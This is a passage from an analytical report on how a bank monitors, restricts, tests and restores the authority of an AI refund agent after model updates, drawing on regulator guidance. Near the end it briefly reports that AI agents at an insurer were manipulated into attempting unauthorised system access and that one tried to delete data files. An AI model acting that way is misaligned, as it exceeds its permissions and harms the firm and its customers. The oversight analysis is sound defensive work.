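Requiring approval is more practical for refunds than for messages because it costs less. At three minutes a check, approving 33 refunds a day costs about 150 dollars a day. The bank in the example already reviews every refund within a day, so checking before payment adds little except a wait for the customer. Approving all 9,000 messages would cost about 40,000 dollars a month and would be worthwhile only if about a quarter of them were wrong. Reverting to the old model version is cheaper if that version still runs, but it changes every action at once because they all depend on the same model.

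The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, described similar responses in the June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Mildly concerning results might call for more testing and closer monitoring. Worse results might call for more human oversight, or for limiting the system to lower-risk areas "until concerns abate". The kill switch the FSB describes can also be gradual, moving work from the system to people without shutting everything down.

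### An announced update

A bank that pins its model version can test a new one before adopting it. With 60 days' notice, it could follow this schedule.

| Days | Stage | What the new version may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suite | Act on invented accounts | No forbidden actions and no clear rise in losses |
| 2–15 | Shadow run | Propose actions that never take effect | Staff have judged every refund on which the versions differ, and found no rise in errors |
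| 16–22 | Small share | Handle 5% of conversations, with approval for refunds | No new kind of failure |
| 23–40 | All conversations | Look up accounts and send messages alone, with approval for refunds | 600 proposed refunds without an error |
| From 41 | Full release | Issue refunds alone | Normal thresholds apply |

In a shadow run, the old version serves the customer while the bank's software sends the same messages to the new version and records what it proposes. The new version's lookups can run for real because they change nothing, but the software has to intercept its refunds and messages. The old version would issue about 467 refunds in two weeks. If the two versions disagreed on 3% of them, as in the suite example, reviewers would examine about 14 differences. They should also check conversations in which only the new version proposed a refund.

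A shadow run compares the two versions reliably only until their replies differ. After that, the customer is responding to the old version, so the run can't show how the new one would have handled the rest of the conversation.

Giving the new version a small share of live traffic works well for lookups but poorly for refunds. With 5% of conversations, it would make about 150 lookups a day but fewer than two refunds. The CUSUM needs about 200 refunds on average to detect a 2% error rate, which would take four months. By then the agent would have made four wrong refunds, and the bank would have lost the same 8,000 dollars. The small share still limits the damage from sudden failures, such as a misread fee rule that would otherwise cause 11 wrong refunds in a day.

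The approval stage is better for testing refunds because it gathers evidence at full speed while reviewers stop most errors. If they catch nine out of ten, four wrong proposals cost the bank about 800 dollars on average. One error would raise the number of refunds needed from 600 to about 950 and extend the stage to day 51. A second error would extend it to about the day the provider retires the old version.

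If the new version fails at any stage, the bank can keep the old one while it looks for a fix. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompts, revising the workflow or activating a fallback, and then validating the system again. Severe actions should probably always require approval, since they are too rare for the agent to build a convincing record.

### An undisclosed change

When the provider changes a model without notice, the new version is already serving customers by the time the bank finds out. The bank therefore has to restrict the agent first and test it afterwards:

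1. The bank's software sends refunds for approval as soon as a repeat check confirms the detector's alarm. Lookups and messages continue.
2. Staff run the suite on the current model and compare the results with those they stored when the bank approved it.
3. Reviewers check every refund since the last clean check, which is at most about 33 if the bank checks daily.
4. Someone asks the provider what happened and looks for recent changes to the bank's own instructions and tools.
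5. The bank restores the agent's authority once it meets written criteria.

Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that the effects of an agent's unexpected action may be hard to spot and can compound if the agent keeps acting in a bank's systems. This is a good reason to restrict the agent before anyone knows what caused the action.

The bank should write the criteria for restoring the agent's authority in advance, because after a quiet week approval can look like wasted effort. It could restore authority over refunds of up to 100 dollars once the test suite passes. Even if 2% of 1,000 such refunds a month were wrong, the bank would mistakenly pay out at most 2,000 dollars, well within its monthly allowance of 10,000. It could restore authority over larger refunds after reviewers have checked 600 refunds, including small ones, and found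 no errors.

### The example, day by day

Suppose the provider changes the model overnight without telling anyone, and the rate of wrong refunds rises from 0.1% to 2%. The errors are evenly spaced, and reviewers find each one on the day it happens.

| Day | A bank that relies on live counts | A bank that also checks the model every morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent issues 33 refunds and nothing looks wrong | The check raises an alarm, a repeat confirms it, and refunds go to approval. Within hours, the suite shows about ten new errors in 500 cases. The bank suspends refunds |
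| 2 | First wrong refund | Reviewers finish checking the overnight refunds |
| 3 | Second wrong refund | Staff handle refunds, at about 500 dollars a day |
| 5 | Third wrong refund; the bank begins an inquiry | Engineers test new instructions on the suite |
| 6 | Fourth wrong refund; the CUSUM raises an alarm and the bank suspends refunds | Refunds return under approval if the suite passes |
| Lost to wrong refunds | $8,000 | Usually under $1,000 |

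On average, a daily check runs half a day after the model changes. By then, the agent has issued about 17 refunds, with an expected loss of about $670. Running the suite on the changed model costs another $45.

The faster response depends on detecting the change, and the cheap detectors may miss a minor update to one of the newest closed models. The bank could also run the suite every week, without waiting for an alarm, for about 2,300 dollars a year. Weekly runs would catch this fault after three and a half days on average, when the loss had reached about 4,700 dollars. They would pay for themselves if a fault this bad occurred at least once every 17 months or so.

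The suite can miss the fault even if staff run it on the right day. Suppose the bank introduced a foreign-transaction fee after the suite was written, and refunds of that fee make up 2% of the total. If the new version got all of them wrong and handled everything else as before, the suite would show no change. The live count would still reach four errors after about six days, and all four would probably involve the new fee. The suite can also miss a fault by chance, which would happen about 15% of the time with the change in this example.

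The test suite is better than the live count at catching a new version that wrongly refuses refunds. The live count leaves out these refusals, but a refusal fails every test case in which the customer is owed money.

### Retired versions and fallback models

A bank can delay moving to a new version only until the provider retires the old one. It should therefore start testing a likely replacement when the provider releases it, without waiting for the retirement notice. With only two weeks' notice, the bank could shorten the shadow run to a week and still try the new version on a small share of traffic. But most of the approval stage would then come after the old version was retired, so the bank couldn't switch back if the new one did badly.

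The bank also needs protection in case the provider serves a new model under an old name. Its software can read the model identifier in each response and hold any refund proposed by a version the bank hasn't approved. This works only if the provider returns the new model's name.

A fallback model takes over when the main one fails or becomes unavailable. An older version from the same provider helps if the new version is bad, but an outage or a serving fault may affect both versions. A model from another provider is more independent, but it needs its own instructions, suite results and thresholds.

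The fallback will also probably have little record in live use. If it handled 5% of refunds in normal times, it would take a year to issue 600. The bank could let the fallback look up accounts and send messages while employees issue the refunds. Employees should also take over any refund conversations under way, since a new model can copy its predecessor's behavior from the conversation history.

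The FSB recommends that exit plans for important uses include either another provider or a way to continue the service manually. At three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), some participants said that switching providers could get harder as models become embedded in agents throughout a firm's core processes.

### Who decides, and what the bank records

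Restricting an agent should be easier than restoring its authority. A day of unnecessary approvals costs about $150, while a day of unsupervised refunds after the bad update costs about $1,300. Any employee monitoring the agent should therefore be able to require approval or suspend refunds immediately. To restore authority, the agent's owner and someone from an independent risk team should both agree that the agent meets the criteria.

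The FSB similarly advises firms to assign monitoring to staff who didn't design the system, and to document who is responsible at each stage. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks with more consequential or autonomous agents may document and test how they would detect a failure, suspend the agent, keep the service running and recover. A bank could rehearse this by stopping its agent from issuing refunds for an afternoon twice a year.

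For each event, the record should contain:

- the trigger, the time and the model identifier
- the action classes affected and the response
- the test results and the refunds reviewed
- any compensation to customers
- who restored the agent's authority, and on what evidence

An incident can also change the thresholds. Suppose the bank had based its 2,000-dollar estimate on eight wrong refunds, and the four new ones cost 3,000 dollars each. The average rises to about 2,330 dollars, so the same monthly allowance covers four wrong refunds instead of five. The bank should also add the failed cases to the suite and consider a hard limit that would have prevented them. If the agent did a lot of damage before anyone responded, the bank may need a stricter response in the table as well as a lower threshold.

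### What banks say they do

The most detailed public accounts come from the FSB, which describes several internationally active banks without naming them. These banks monitor vendors' release notes for AI features they haven't approved, reassess vendors periodically and write contracts that require notice of changes. When a vendor discloses too little, the banks turn to outside attestations, indemnities or their own tests. The FSB doesn't report how quickly the banks noticed any particular update.

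Another large bank in the FSB's draft postponed the release of a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the new model didn't consistently outperform the existing non-AI one and that its training data didn't represent live conditions, so the bank kept the old model. This release gate worked as intended, although the bank had built the new model itself and could take its time.

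Tests at a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation, and that one agent tried to delete data files. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports these findings from the FSB's final guidance. A bank should include such attacks in the test suite for every new version.

Many banks may not yet be ready for a full response plan. After a roundtable with model risk managers from ten banks and building societies, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reported gaps in how firms listed, monitored and validated their AI models. A bank without a complete list of its AI models can't tell which agents a provider's update affects.

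### Objections

Providers may release models faster than banks can validate them. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that traditional validation would be unsustainable in its current form as agents spread, and suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also identifies a need to move away from validation at deployment.

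The schedule above would be too slow to repeat for every release. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias four times in five months, and running the 40-day schedule four times would have taken longer than that. A bank that pins its version can skip some releases, and it needs the long approval stage only for risky actions. But if the provider retires versions quickly, the bank may have to require approval for refunds during much of the year.

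Delaying an update also delays its fixes. If a new version halved the rate of wrong refunds, each month of delay would cost the bank 1,000 dollars. The bad update in the example costs an extra 38,000 dollars a month, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of such an update is above about 2.6%. If fraudsters are already exploiting a flaw in the old version, waiting could cost more, so the bank could run the suite, adopt the fix the same day and require approval for refunds.

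Human approval can become routine. In May 2026, Bank of England and FSB officials questioned its value as a way to manage AI risk (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They said that checking individual outputs is inadequate for generative AI and that firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. Members of a Bank of England advisory group had already noted in February that keeping a human in the loop could come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents (Bank of England, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*).

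The FSB strengthened its advice on human oversight in October. In its final guidance, it said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents don't reason like humans.

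These positions are compatible if approval is one control among several and someone is responsible for the whole process. A reviewer who checks 33 refunds a day for 18 days after an update is more likely to stay alert than one who checks thousands of messages indefinitely. The bank still needs hard limits and should plant errors to test the reviewers. The FSB's draft also suggested investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changes.

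Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds could cause too many false alarms. For refunds, the warning level, the repeated daily check and the CUSUM would together give about two a year. That seems manageable, but a bank that monitored dozens of actions this way could have one every week or two. Inquiries can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, but staff may well stop taking them seriously. Software should therefore start the suite and switch refunds to approval automatically, so that neither step depends on someone reading an email.

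Finally, many banks may depend on the same provider and fail together. The FCA's review expects the risk to shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending to acting. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how automated decisions could affect markets when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity. A bank's thresholds can limit its own losses but can't stop other banks from suspending their agents on the same day, and a fallback provider might not have enough capacity for all the banks.

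Banks could detect shared faults sooner by pooling their results, and the FSB already encourages firms to share information about incidents and deteriorating performance. If ten banks like the one in the example all received the bad update, together they would issue 200 refunds in about 14 hours, compared with six days for one bank. A joint CUSUM would raise its alarm after about four wrong refunds across all ten banks, at a total cost of 8,000 dollars. If each bank waited for its own alarm, together they would lose about 80,000 dollars. The banks would need to use the same model version and judge refunds in the same way. A fault that affected only one bank's instructions would also be harder to see in the combined data.
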